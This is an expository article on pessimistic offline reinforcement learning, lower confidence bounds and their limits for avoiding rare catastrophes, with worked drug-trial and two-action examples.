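# Pessimism about expected return and the avoidance of catastrophe in reinforcement learning

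## What do pessimism and catastrophe avoidance each ask of a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (a patient's vital signs, say, or the position of a robot's joints), takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. Most authors discount it: a reward that comes t steps later counts for only γ^t of its face value, with γ a little below 1. Because chance plays a part in the environment, the same policy yields different returns on different runs, and the usual objective is the average over all of them, the expected return:

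J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π stands for the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the successive rewards.

Two lines of research are based on the view that an agent should not simply maximize its best estimate of J. Pessimistic methods use a cautious estimate instead. Methods for avoiding catastrophe are meant to ensure that the agent almost never does something nobody can undo. Both kinds of agent are called safe or conservative, so a reader could easily assume that a pessimistic agent also avoids catastrophe.

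### Learning from a fixed dataset

In its textbook form, reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error. This is harmless in a simulator, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that patients, students and customers are hard to simulate, so an agent's poor early decisions would affect real people. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards, produced by some other policy, and must find a good policy without further interaction with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents health care as a natural case, since nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients, but real patients' treatment histories can serve as the dataset, with tests and treatments as the actions.

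To do better than the physicians in the records, a policy must sometimes act differently from them. The learner therefore has to estimate the effects of treatments that the physicians seldom or never chose in the same situation. Levine and colleagues call the underlying problem distributional shift, because the learner trains on the states and actions of one policy while its own policy will encounter different ones. A dataset's coverage of a policy is how well it represents the states and actions that the policy would visit.

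Thin coverage makes estimates noisy, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients who took a standard drug, 80% of whom recovered, and of three patients for each of twenty other drugs. If each of the other drugs has a true recovery rate of 50%, the chance that all three of its patients recovered is 1/8. The chance that at least one of the twenty has a perfect record is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93%. A learner that compares average recovery rates will therefore very probably recommend a drug much worse than the standard one.

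When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the error also spreads between states. Many methods estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking this maximum tends to select an overestimate, which the update then carries back to earlier states. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the overrated action, as an online learner would. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), stabilizing techniques from online learning or large amounts of data reduce the overestimation only slightly.

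Pessimism is the standard answer. The learner scores each option by a deliberately low estimate, which is lower when there are fewer data. A common choice is a lower confidence bound, an estimate that lies below the true expected return with a stated probability. If all three patients given a new drug recovered, a 95% lower bound on its recovery rate is about 37%, since a drug with that recovery rate would still produce such a record one time in twenty. The bound for the standard drug is about 79%, so the learner prefers the standard drug.

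### Two kinds of uncertainty

That correction works on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) separates this from aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the environment itself. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin is fair, 100 flips estimate its probability of heads with a standard error of 0.05, and 10,000 flips reduce that error to 0.005, but the next flip remains just as unpredictable.

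The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example implies. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty may count as ignorance in one model and luck in another. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. A blood test, for example, might identify the one patient in a thousand whom a drug will kill. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the distinction contradictory and proposes a replacement. A rough distinction is enough here. Once the model and the measurements are fixed, uncertainty is epistemic if more records of the same kind would reduce it, and aleatoric otherwise.

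A rare disaster can come from a lack of data or from chance. A surgical robot may attempt a manoeuvre that appears nowhere in its data and happens to be lethal; more data would have exposed the danger. Or a drug may kill one patient in a thousand, and a million records will only make that figure more precise. Pessimism mainly addresses the first case. It subtracts a margin for ignorance from the estimated return, and this margin shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. For the well-studied drug, the cautious estimate ends up just below the true expected return, and the deaths affect the choice only by lowering that average.

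### Catastrophe, and how an average can hide it

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle as well as society-scale disasters. A catastrophe is an outcome that cannot be undone and that no later reward makes acceptable. The second condition is needed because acceptable acts, such as burning a litre of fuel, can also be irreversible. Formal models often represent a catastrophe as an absorbing failure state, which the agent cannot leave once entered.

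Much of learning theory leaves such states out. Plaut and colleagues note that results on online reinforcement learning typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh each episode. Methods can come to depend on these resets. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compared learning methods on tasks whose hazards grow steadily harder to escape. Without resets, every method ended in the trap, including several designed for safety or for finding the way back, while ordinary methods with resets kept learning stably. Because the tasks contain traps by design, the result is evidence that these methods rely on resets, but it doesn't show how common such traps are elsewhere.

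Even a correct average can mislead about irreversible harm. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. Per trip, the direct route averages about 89 points and the safe one earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing more. The rewards are non-ergodic, meaning the average over many robots at one moment differs from the average over time for a single robot.

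The problem depends partly on how many trips the expected return covers. Over n trips, the direct route brings an expected total of 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n) points, because a destroyed robot makes no further deliveries, while the safe route brings 80n. The safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip onward, so counting the robot's whole working life is enough to make expected return favour caution. This works only when the disaster ends the agent's own rewards. A system that treats thousands of patients continues to collect rewards after one of them dies, so counting over a longer period does not change the result. García and Fernández (2015) make the general point in their survey of safe reinforcement learning that maximizing long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses.

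An average can also leave out a disaster because none occurred in the sample. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Even an accident rate slightly above one in 100 million miles would then make the expected return negative, though nearly every test drive would look perfect. Their simulated humanoid, whose task was to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 episodes would have about a 91% chance of containing no falls.

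### The two goals, and an example

Someone who designs for pessimism wants a high expected return that comes with a guarantee. From the dataset the learner computes a figure L(π) that lies below J(π) with, say, 95% confidence, and it chooses the policy for which L is highest. Someone who designs against catastrophe fixes a period of use, T steps long, and wants the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period to stay very low. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe at the first step, p₂ the chance at the second step given that the first passed safely, and so on, the chance of getting through the whole period is

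(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

and this product is what Plaut and colleagues want their agent to maximize.

Each goal involves a small probability, but the two have little to do with each other. The 5% in the pessimistic guarantee is the chance that L came out above the average return J because the dataset was unrepresentative. The catastrophe probability is the chance of a catastrophe when the agent is used, and it can be large even when L is valid and almost equal to J.

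The product also behaves differently from an average over steps. Suppose an agent's chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Over 1,000 steps its average risk per step is about 0.65%, and this average keeps falling towards zero as the period lengthens, so by that measure the agent is learning well. But its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1000/1001, or 1 in 1,001.

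The simplest case that separates the two goals has one state and two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.9. Action B gives a reward of 1, except that with probability 0.001 it causes a catastrophe and gives 0. The expected rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.999 for B. Suppose each use of an action is a separate, independent run, as when each concerns a different patient, so a catastrophe in one run does not affect the rewards in the others.

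| Number of uses | Expected total from A | Expected total from B | Chance of at least one catastrophe with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99.9 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,995 | 99.3% |

The last column is 1 − 0.999^n for n uses, which gives 1 − 0.368, or 63%, at n = 1,000. Expected return favours B by the same proportion in every row. The example gives the probabilities exactly, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. To keep the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 uses below 1%, a designer would need an action with a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per use, a hundredth of B's.

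The example depends on two assumptions. First, the reward function treats a catastrophe as no worse than a missed payoff, so it assigns both a payoff of 0. Second, payoffs continue after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe ended them, as the destruction of the delivery robot does, B's expected total over 1,000 uses would drop to about 632, and A would have the higher expected return.

Conversely, an agent that never acts may be perfectly safe and earn nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) states explicitly that avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment is not generally enough for high reward there.

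### Where the goals came from

The pessimistic goal grew out of statistics. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces this form of guarantee to Leslie Valiant's work on classification, which Strehl, Li and Littman later adapted to sequential decisions. Under such a guarantee, after a stated amount of data, the expected return of the learner's policy is, with a stated probability, within a stated distance of the best policy's. This distance is called the policy's suboptimality. Steier motivates such guarantees with examples that sound like safety cases, such as a clinical trial that cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment while an algorithm converges, but the guaranteed quantity is still an average. Pessimism entered offline theory as a way to require less of the data. Jiang and Xie present it as a way to learn from a dataset that covers one good policy well,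 where earlier guarantees needed coverage of every candidate.

The other goal, avoiding catastrophe, came from settings where an operator must keep out of certain states. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines a policy's risk as the probability that it enters an error state, and its method searches for good policies whose risk stays below a user-set limit. The test case was a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the error states are known in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the harder case of an environment too complex for anyone to list the bad outcomes in advance. The goal is an agent that, with high probability, never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, and the agent can hand decisions to a mentor, a trusted person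 or policy. The paper also calls this agent pessimistic, and the agent also maximizes a worst-case expected reward.

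## What does a pessimistic offline algorithm guarantee?

In the drug example, the learner made a single decision, so it needed only one subtraction per drug. When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the learner has to subtract at every step, because overestimating the value of one state also raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, presented an algorithm that does this, pessimistic value iteration, and proved a limit on how far its policy's expected return can fall below that of an optimal policy.

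### Pessimistic value iteration

Suppose each run lasts H steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the dataset contains K runs. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. When it reaches step h, it already has a cautious value for every state at step h + 1 (after the last step, all values are zero). It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each state s and action a, it estimates from the data the immediate reward plus the average cautious value of the next state. This sum is the Bellman backup.
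2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger where the data are thinner.
3. It raises negative results to 0 and lowers any result that exceeds the number of steps left, since no true value lies outside that range.
4. In each state it selects the action with the highest result, and uses that result as the state's cautious value at step h. It then moves back to step h − 1.

When the states and actions are few enough to count, the penalty is roughly β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s. An action with 400 records gets about half the penalty of one with 100. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. They estimate the backup by regression, and their penalty is larger for combinations of features that the dataset seldom contains.

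The factor β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup lies within the penalty Γ of the true one for all states, actions and steps at once. Online methods often add the same quantity to the estimate as a bonus instead of subtracting it, so that the agent tries actions it has little data on.

### Why the loss is limited

The main argument takes one line. Suppose that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every candidate policy. Let π̂ be the candidate with the highest L, and π* the one with the highest true expected return. Then

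J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*)

The first inequality holds because J(π̂) is at least L(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest L. So the learner loses at most the amount by which it underestimated the best policy. If the estimate for π* is off by at most b, and L is that estimate minus b, the loss is at most 2b. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats this inequality as folklore and notes that it holds whatever the structure of the problem.

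For the 21 drugs, all the lower bounds have to hold at once, so each must be somewhat lower than before. With 95% joint confidence, the bound for a new drug that cured all three of its patients drops from 37% to about 13%, while the bound for the standard drug stays near 79%. If all the bounds hold, the drug with the highest bound has a true recovery rate of at least about 79%. But if one of these new drugs really cures 95% of patients, the learner has underestimated it by 82 percentage points, and the inequality permits a loss of that size. If the standard drug cures 80%, the actual loss from choosing it is 15 points.

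For sequences of decisions, Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality into three terms. Let Q̂(s, a) be the algorithm's cautious value for action a in state s, and let ι(s, a) be the true backup minus Q̂(s, a). It is positive where the algorithm underestimates and negative where it overestimates. Writing E with a policy as subscript for the average over runs of that policy, and Σ for the sum over the H steps,

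suboptimality = −E_π̂[Σ ι] + E_π*[Σ ι] + E_π*[Σ (Q̂(s, π*) − Q̂(s, π̂))]

The first term is how much the algorithm overestimated along its own policy's path. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, because the policy and the errors come from the same dataset. For a policy fixed in advance, unbiased errors would average to zero, but a policy chosen for its high estimates tends to have errors in its favour, as the barely tested drugs did.

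The second term, the intrinsic uncertainty, measures underestimation along the path of the best policy. That path does not depend on the dataset, so nothing selects for unusually large errors there. The term still matters when the data contain little about what the best policy does.

The last term, the optimization error, is the algorithm's estimate for the best policy's actions minus its estimate for the actions it selected. It is never positive, because the algorithm always selects the action with the highest estimate.

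The penalty removes the first term too. If Γ covers the estimation error, the algorithm never overestimates a backup, and it underestimates by at most 2Γ: up to Γ from the error itself and another Γ from the subtraction. This leaves

suboptimality ≤ 2 E_π*[Σ Γ(s, a)]

Jin and colleagues also proved that the remaining loss is largely unavoidable. Every algorithm has some linear problem and dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant times the same sum without β. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ, up to a constant, by a factor of β, which grows with the number of features and the length of a run.

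### Covering one good policy

The bound adds up penalties only along the path of the best policy, so thin data elsewhere do not loosen it. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express this with a coverage coefficient. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the share of its time, suitably discounted, that it spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record in the dataset is of that pair. The coefficient C is the smallest number for which

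d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a) for every s and a

C equals 1 if the data come from π itself, and it is infinite if π sometimes does something the data can never contain. Single-policy coverage requires C to be finite for one good policy, while all-policy coverage requires it to be finite even for the policy the data cover worst.

The two can differ greatly. The hospital has 10,060 records, 10,000 of them for the standard drug. If each drug's share of the records is its sampling probability, C is 1.006 for always giving the standard drug and about 3,353 for always giving one of the new ones. A guarantee that requires coverage of all policies depends on the larger figure, even if the standard drug is best.

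Rashidinejad and colleagues found that in bandits, which are problems with a single decision and no states to tell apart, the LCB rule loses at most about √(C/n) with n records, ignoring logarithms, where C is the value for the best action. In the drug example, their explicit bound puts the loss below 5.5 percentage points with 95% probability if the standard drug is best. Four times as many records would halve that figure to 2.7 points, and a hundred times as many would reduce it to about half a point. The bound for pessimistic value iteration also shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as 1/√K, provided the data cover the best policy well enough. Equivalently, as Steier writes, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε².

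Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data has no such guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for any dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a problem where the best action supplies more than 90% of the data on average and this rule still has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

Even if the dataset does not cover the best policy, the LCB rule does nearly as well as any policy the dataset does cover. It may also do better than whoever produced the data. Jin and colleagues point out that thousands of records of a poor action do no harm, as long as the good actions appear often enough.

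Coverage here concerns states and actions, which is much less demanding than coverage of whole sequences. Suppose a coin toss chose between two treatments at each of 20 steps. Any particular sequence of treatments would occur on average in one run in 1,048,576, while each treatment would account for about half the records. Jiang and Xie show that, for this reason, a standard way of evaluating policies, which reweights complete runs, can need exponentially more data as the number of steps grows. Methods that estimate values avoid this problem but need stronger assumptions about the functions they fit. Jiang and Xie note that repeated regression can diverge even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the correct answer. Steier warns that applying the bounds for linear problems to arbitrary features from a deep network can give misleading confidence.

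### Practical methods

A penalty that provably covers the estimation error is hard to construct for neural networks, so most practical methods use a substitute. The descriptions of earlier methods below follow the related work review in Chatterjee (2026), *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*.

Conservative Q-learning changes the estimated values directly, by penalizing high values for actions outside the dataset during training. This makes the policy less likely to choose those actions. The penalty is closest to step 2 of pessimistic value iteration, but its strength is a setting of the algorithm and isn't tied to a stated confidence level.

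MOPO and MOReL learn a model of the environment and then plan in it. MOPO lowers the rewards of simulated runs where the model is uncertain, for instance where separately trained models disagree. When a simulated run goes beyond what the data cover, MOReL sends it into an absorbing "unknown" state. This state formally resembles the absorbing failure state that stands for catastrophe, but a run enters it because data are missing, whether or not anything harmful would happen there.

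TD3+BC constrains the policy instead of lowering the value estimates. It adds a term to an ordinary online algorithm that rewards imitating the actions in the dataset. The link to pessimism is clearest in bandits. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that as the weight on the LCB penalty grows, the rule becomes choosing the action that appears most often in the dataset. This imitation does better than the LCB rule when the best action makes up more than half of the data, with an expected loss that falls exponentially in n, but it can fail completely when the best action makes up less than half.

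Chatterjee's own method, BCPO, combines a penalty on values with imitation. It starts from a probability distribution over models and values, updates this distribution on the dataset, and scores each action by

average value − β × standard deviation of the value

where both are taken over the updated distribution. The result is a credible lower bound. It expresses a degree of belief given this dataset and a prior, whereas a confidence bound concerns how often a procedure succeeds over many possible datasets. A further penalty keeps the policy close to an estimate of the one that produced the data. The test on real offline data used 3,030 recorded transitions from CartPole, a simple simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart.

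Chatterjee also claims to prove that, for finite problems, the method's cautious values are below the true ones with high probability. The proof has a gap because it requires each update to shrink differences between value estimates by the discount factor γ, but the calculation gives only a factor of γ(1 + b), where b is a margin for uncertainty about transitions. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1 only if b is below about 0.01. Getting b that low at 95% confidence in a problem with 550 state-action pairs would require nearly 200,000 records of every pair.

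### Is optimism just as good?

Jin and colleagues concluded that pessimism is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a substantially better worst case. Xiao and colleagues disputed that this singles out pessimism. They studied bandits in which action i has nᵢ records, and compared rules that choose the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√nᵢ

A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with few records. For every α in a range symmetric around zero, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where k is the number of actions, n_min is the smallest number of records for any action, and δ depends on both. No rule can have a worst-case loss below a constant times 1/√n_min. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic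 factor.

The two results are compatible because they define the worst case differently. Xiao and colleagues hold the numbers of records fixed and let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest records. Every rule can do badly in that case. With three patients on the least-used drug, their upper limit on the loss is above 1, but a loss in recovery rate can never exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out. Jin and colleagues measure the loss relative to the uncertainty about the best policy, so they allow an algorithm to lose more when the data contain little information about that policy.

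Comparing algorithms problem by problem does not identify a single best one either. Xiao and colleagues proved that no algorithm is best on every problem, even up to a constant factor. Any algorithm that does as well as possible on some problem does arbitrarily worse, relative to what is achievable, on another.

The remaining argument for the LCB rule is that the problems that suit it are more likely to arise. It does well if the dataset has many records of at least one good action. The optimistic rule needs many records of every action worse than some good one, since otherwise it may choose a bad action with few records. Xiao and colleagues compared their upper bounds for the two rules when a random subset of the actions has unlimited records and each of the others has one. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, the bound for the LCB rule is lower in at least 99.6% of cases. With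 two actions, one of them well recorded, this is guaranteed in only 50% of cases. In simulations, the LCB rule was also the best of the three rules on a larger share of problems as the number of actions rose.

They also proved that the loss of the LCB rule stays within a logarithmic factor of the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, while the losses of the other two rules can exceed that difficulty by any factor. This favours pessimism only if one accepts that difficulty as the right standard for judging the rules. The standard is reasonable when the data come from people who were trying to do well, such as physicians, because good actions are then likely to be common in the data. This standard is harder to justify when the best treatment has rarely been used.

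### The terms of the guarantee

For a comparison policy π_c that the dataset covers, the guarantee has the form

P( J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ξ

where ε shrinks roughly as √(C/n) and C is the coverage coefficient of π_c. It quantifies the following:

- An expectation over outcomes. J is an average over runs, so a rare disaster counts only through that average.
- A comparison with the best covered policy. The learned policy does nearly as well as π_c in expected return. If every covered policy is poor, the learned policy may be poor as well.
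- A confidence level over datasets. The probability ξ is the chance that an unrepresentative dataset makes the bound fail, not the chance of a bad run.

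## Can a policy chosen by lower confidence bound still cause a rare catastrophe?

Yes, and this can happen even when the pessimistic guarantee holds. In the two-action example, A always pays 0.9, while B pays 1 but has a 0.001 chance of a catastrophe that pays 0. The example shows the problem when the learner doesn't know these facts and has only records of past payoffs.

### When the catastrophe pays 0

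The learner needs a lower confidence bound for each action. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state in a convenient form. If n independent payoffs all lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ their true mean is no lower than

average payoff − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the penalty is 1.224/√n, which is 0.173 for 50 records and 0.012 for 10,000. The LCB rule chooses the action with the higher bound.

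| Records of A | Records of B | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50, no catastrophe | 0.888 | 0.827 | A |
| 10,000 | 500, no catastrophe | 0.888 | 0.945 | B |
| 10,000 | 500, 28 catastrophes | 0.888 | 0.889 | B |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.900 | 0.999 | B |

In the first row, the rule rejects B because B has too few records, not because B is dangerous. An action that always returned 1 and never harmed anyone would have left the same 50 records, and the rule would have rejected it with the same bound. Once B has 119 records without a catastrophe, the rule chooses it, and there is an 89% chance that the first 119 uses of B include no catastrophe.

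The rule can choose B even when the data contain catastrophes. In the third row, B's records show 28 catastrophes, 56 times as many as the true rate predicts, and the rule still chooses B. With one more, it would choose A. (These are 95% bounds for each action separately. For 95% confidence in both at once, the penalties would be 11% larger, and the rule would still choose B with up to 26 catastrophes instead of 28.) With unlimited data, both penalties vanish and the rule permanently chooses B because B has the higher mean.

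### When the catastrophe costs 1,000

A payoff of 0 may be too high for a catastrophe. If the payoff is −1,000 instead, B's mean is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, far below A's 0.9, so a learner that knew the true means would choose A. But payoffs then range from −1,000 to 1, and the Hoeffding penalty grows in proportion to the range, to about 1,225/√n.

| Records of A | Records of B | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
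|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500, no catastrophe | −53.89 | −53.79 | B |
| 10,000 | 500, no catastrophe | −11.35 | −53.79 | A |
| 500 | 10,000, 10 catastrophes | −53.89 | −12.25 | B |

In the first row the penalties are equal and cancel out. Xiao and colleagues note that when all actions have the same number of records, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all choose the action with the highest average. The chance that 500 records of B contain no catastrophe is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. In that case B's average is 1, and the rule picks B, the worse action. The payoff of −1,000 has no effect on the average because it never appears in the records. If the records contain one catastrophe, B's average drops to about −1.0 and the rule picks A, so a severe payoff helps the rule avoid B once the data include the event.

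The guarantee holds even in the 61% of cases where the rule makes the wrong choice. B's lower bound of −53.79 is valid because its true mean is −0.001, and the actual loss of 0.901 per use is far below the guarantee's limit of 54.8.

In the other two rows, the numbers of records determine the choice, because the penalties are much larger than the ordinary payoffs. The rule gets the second row right, but only because A has more records. In the third row it picks B, although B's records contain ten catastrophes and A's contain none. B would need 426 catastrophes in its 10,000 records before the rule chose A. More generally, Xiao and colleagues write that if the well-recorded actions are all bad, the LCB rule selects a bad one, because it is pessimistic about the good actions that have few records. An action needs about 1.85 million records before its Hoeffding penalty falls to 0.9, the true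 difference between A and B.

### From lost return to catastrophe probability

A guarantee about expected return does imply some limit on the risk of catastrophe, if catastrophes are costly enough. Suppose a run without a catastrophe returns at most G, and a run with one returns at most G − D, so that a catastrophe costs at least D. If p is the probability that a run of the learned policy π̂ contains a catastrophe, then

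J(π̂) ≤ (1 − p)G + p(G − D) = G − pD

Let V* be the expected return of the best policy and ε the suboptimality that the guarantee allows, so that J(π̂) ≥ V* − ε. Combining the two inequalities gives

p ≤ (G − V* + ε)/D

The limit holds with the same confidence as the guarantee itself.

Part of this limit, (G − V*)/D, remains even if the learner does as well as the best policy. In the example with a payoff of −1,000, G is 1, V* is 0.9 and D is 1,001, so this part is about 1 in 10,000. These figures alone can't give a tighter limit, because an action that caused the catastrophe with exactly that probability and otherwise paid 1 would average 0.9, the same as A. Over 1,000 uses, that action would have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. In longer tasks, the gap between G and V* also includes ordinary bad luck, since G is the highest possible return from a run without a catastrophe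 and V* is an average over runs.

The remaining part, ε/D, comes from limited data. Every record of A shows 0.9, so A's bound lies below its true mean by exactly the penalty, ε. If B's bound is valid, the policy the rule chooses has an expected return at most ε below A's. With 500 records of A, ε is 54.8 and ε/D is 5.5%, about 55 times B's actual risk.

A larger D does not lower this figure. If the catastrophe has a payoff of −100,000, (G − V*)/D falls to about 1 in a million, but the range of payoffs is about 100 times as wide, so ε rises to about 5,473 and ε/D is still 5.5%. The same effect appears when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in the results of Jin and colleagues. To fit a payoff of −1,000 into that interval, a designer has to compress the scale until A's payoff and B's ordinary payoff differ by only 0.0001. Jiang and Xie's bounds for sequences of decisions also grow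 in proportion to the largest possible return, with a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

So with Hoeffding bounds, only more data reduces ε/D, and it does so slowly. The learner would need about 15 billion records of A to bring ε/D down to 1 in 100,000, the risk per use that gives a 99% chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 uses.

### What variance-aware bounds improve

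Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it gives A, which never varies, the same penalty as an action whose payoffs swing between the extremes. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound that takes the observed variation into account. For payoffs between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, the penalty is

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The learner can compute the penalty from the records alone. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that estimating the variance, instead of knowing it, loosens the bound relatively little. For other ranges of payoffs, the learner multiplies the penalty by the width of the range.

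For A the sample variance is zero, so only the last term remains, and it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 500 records, ε/D falls from 5.5% to 1.7%. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 861,000 records instead of 15 billion. Maurer and Pontil find a similar gain for a learning method that penalizes sample variance. If some optimal option has zero variance, the method's loss can shrink as 1/n, and they give a case where the loss from choosing by the plain average shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

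This greatly improves the guarantee, but it does not remove the error in the example. If neither action's 500 records include a catastrophe, B's sample variance is also zero, so both actions get a penalty of 17.3 and the rule still picks B. In the version where the catastrophe has a reward of 0, the tighter bounds make the rule pick B after 87 records without a catastrophe instead of 119.

With n records, even a better formula could not rule out catastrophe probabilities far below 1/n. If an action causes a catastrophe 0.6% of the time, there is still a one-in-twenty chance that 500 records of it will contain none, so 500 records without a catastrophe cannot exclude that risk with 95% confidence.

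### Three ways past the bound

A policy chosen by lower confidence bound can still cause a rare catastrophe because its expected return is high despite the risk, because the data contain no example of the catastrophe, or because the function approximator estimates the risk incorrectly. In any of these cases, a designer might make the learner more pessimistic by subtracting a larger penalty for the same data, but how much this helps depends on the cause.

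When the catastrophe yields 0, B is the better action under the designer's objective despite the risk, and a perfectly informed learner would choose it too. A larger penalty can delay this choice but not prevent it. With 10,000 records of A and 500 clean records of B (records without a catastrophe), multiplying both penalties by 2.4 makes the rule choose A. Another 50 clean records of B reverse the choice. If B has at least as many records as A and all of B's are clean, no multiplier makes the rule choose A. Avoiding the risk requires a different objective, because the estimates are not at fault.

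When the catastrophe gives a reward of −1,000 and B's records happen to contain no catastrophes, the objective is right but the data are misleading. A larger penalty helps here if the dangerous action has fewer records than a safe alternative, as in the second row of the table. But the rule treats every action with few records the same way. With 10,000 records of A, it will not choose the harmless action that always gives a reward of 1, which is better than A, until that action has 9,839 records. This requirement does protect against B, because that many uses of B would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe. That protection depends on the data containing more records of the safe action than of B, because with equal numbers the penalties cancel, whatever their size.

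The calculations so far kept a separate average for each action. Larger problems require a function approximator, such as a linear model or a neural network, which estimates the values of some states and actions from records of others. Its confidence interval can then be narrow even for an action that nobody has tried. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 12 milligrams, and any larger dose is lethal. If the learner fits a straight line to records of doses spread evenly from 0 to 10 milligrams, its confidence interval at 13 is only about one and a half times as wide as at 10. More records in the same range narrow both intervals and so strengthen the false conclusion that the lethal dose is the best one.

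The theory excludes this case by assumption. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) gives each policy the lowest value it has under any linear reward function that remains plausible. This value is a valid lower bound only if the true reward function is linear and among the plausible ones. Jiang and Xie describe a more general method, which keeps every value function in a chosen class that fits the data well enough and judges a policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it. They can prove that this value is a lower bound if the class contains the policy's true value function. A class of straight lines doesn't contain a function that rises up to 12 milligrams and then drops, so the method may discard every candidate that would have revealed the danger, or the class may never have contained one.

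Deep methods face a related problem because they have no count of records. *UNIQ* (2026) trains an ensemble of value estimates and subtracts κσ from the value of the next state, where σ is the disagreement within the ensemble and κ sets the penalty's strength. The paper presents this as a form of lower confidence bound that uses disagreement in place of a measure of coverage. But networks trained on the same data can make the same error. Where they agree on a value that is too high, σ is close to zero, so raising κ barely changes the penalty.

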